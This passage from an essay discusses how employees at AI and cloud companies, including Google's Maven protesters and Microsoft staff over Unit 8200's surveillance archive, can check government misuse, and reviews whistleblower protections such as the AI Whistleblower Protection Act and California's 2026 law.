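The 2018 protest probably succeeded partly because Maven was a small contract and Google had little military business to lose. By 2026 Google's competitors had signed similar deals, and the Pentagon had just shown what it might do to a company that refused. The departures made the contract more widely known, but there is no sign that they changed its terms.

Forethought proposes that researchers from several companies organise, so that a government could not just switch to another supplier. Each researcher would pledge not to work on certain uses, and their high salaries suggest that employers would struggle to replace them. The model is the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. It supported the law that put atomic energy under civilian control. Researchers would keep this bargaining power only while companies needed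 them, and AI may eventually do much of their work too.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's employees appear to have achieved more, with help from people who had seen the surveillance. Staff had protested for months against the company's work for Israel before the Guardian reported in August 2025 on the phone calls that Unit 8200 stored on Microsoft's cloud. Some protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company dismissed several of them. On 25 September, Smith announced that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report and that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

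Microsoft enforced its own ban on mass surveillance of civilians, which few suppliers have done against an intelligence agency. But Smith said the company had looked only at its business records, because it had promised not to read customers' data. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings and planned to store them with Amazon. The unit therefore probably kept its archive despite losing Microsoft as a supplier.

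The press reports alone might have forced a review, so it is difficult to say how much the protests contributed. The protests at least made it harder for managers to treat the story as one newspaper's complaint.

The case also shows how little supplier staff can see by themselves. They could notice enormous storage, but people from Israeli intelligence had to explain what was in it. Google's protesters likewise warned that harmful uses in classified work "may occur without our knowledge", in a letter quoted in Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). Contracts that forbid a company to keep any data make the problem worse. Contracts could instead give a few cleared employees regular summaries of how an agency used the product and let them report to an independent body, though an agency would have obvious reasons to resist.

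### Protecting suppliers' staff

Many of these insiders work at companies less famous than Google. Biddle observes in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) that contractors now sell capabilities once associated with the NSA or CIA. An employee of a small surveillance firm doesn't have thousands of colleagues to join her in a petition, so she depends more on the law.

The 2018 protection for intelligence contractors covers lawful disclosures to official recipients. It does not help an engineer who is fired for a sit-in, or one who tells a reporter about a contract. The employer can also threaten to sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for using whistleblower protection to counter such commercial secrecy. Her example is Christopher Wylie, who risked a lawsuit to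 reveal that the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. A 2016 federal law already lets people report a suspected crime by disclosing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but not to a newspaper.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would forbid retaliation against employees and contractors who tell a regulator, Congress or their own managers about dangerous security flaws in AI or breaches of federal law involving it. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to take these rights away. The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of 2025.

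California has gone further than Congress, although its law would rarely help against an intelligence agency. Since January 2026, the law has protected employees who assess safety risks at the largest AI developers if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires those companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it defines a catastrophic danger as something like 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, which secret surveillance would hardly ever cause. The definition also excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so an engineer who suspected a programme was illegal might first have to show that the government's lawyers were wrong to consider it lawful.
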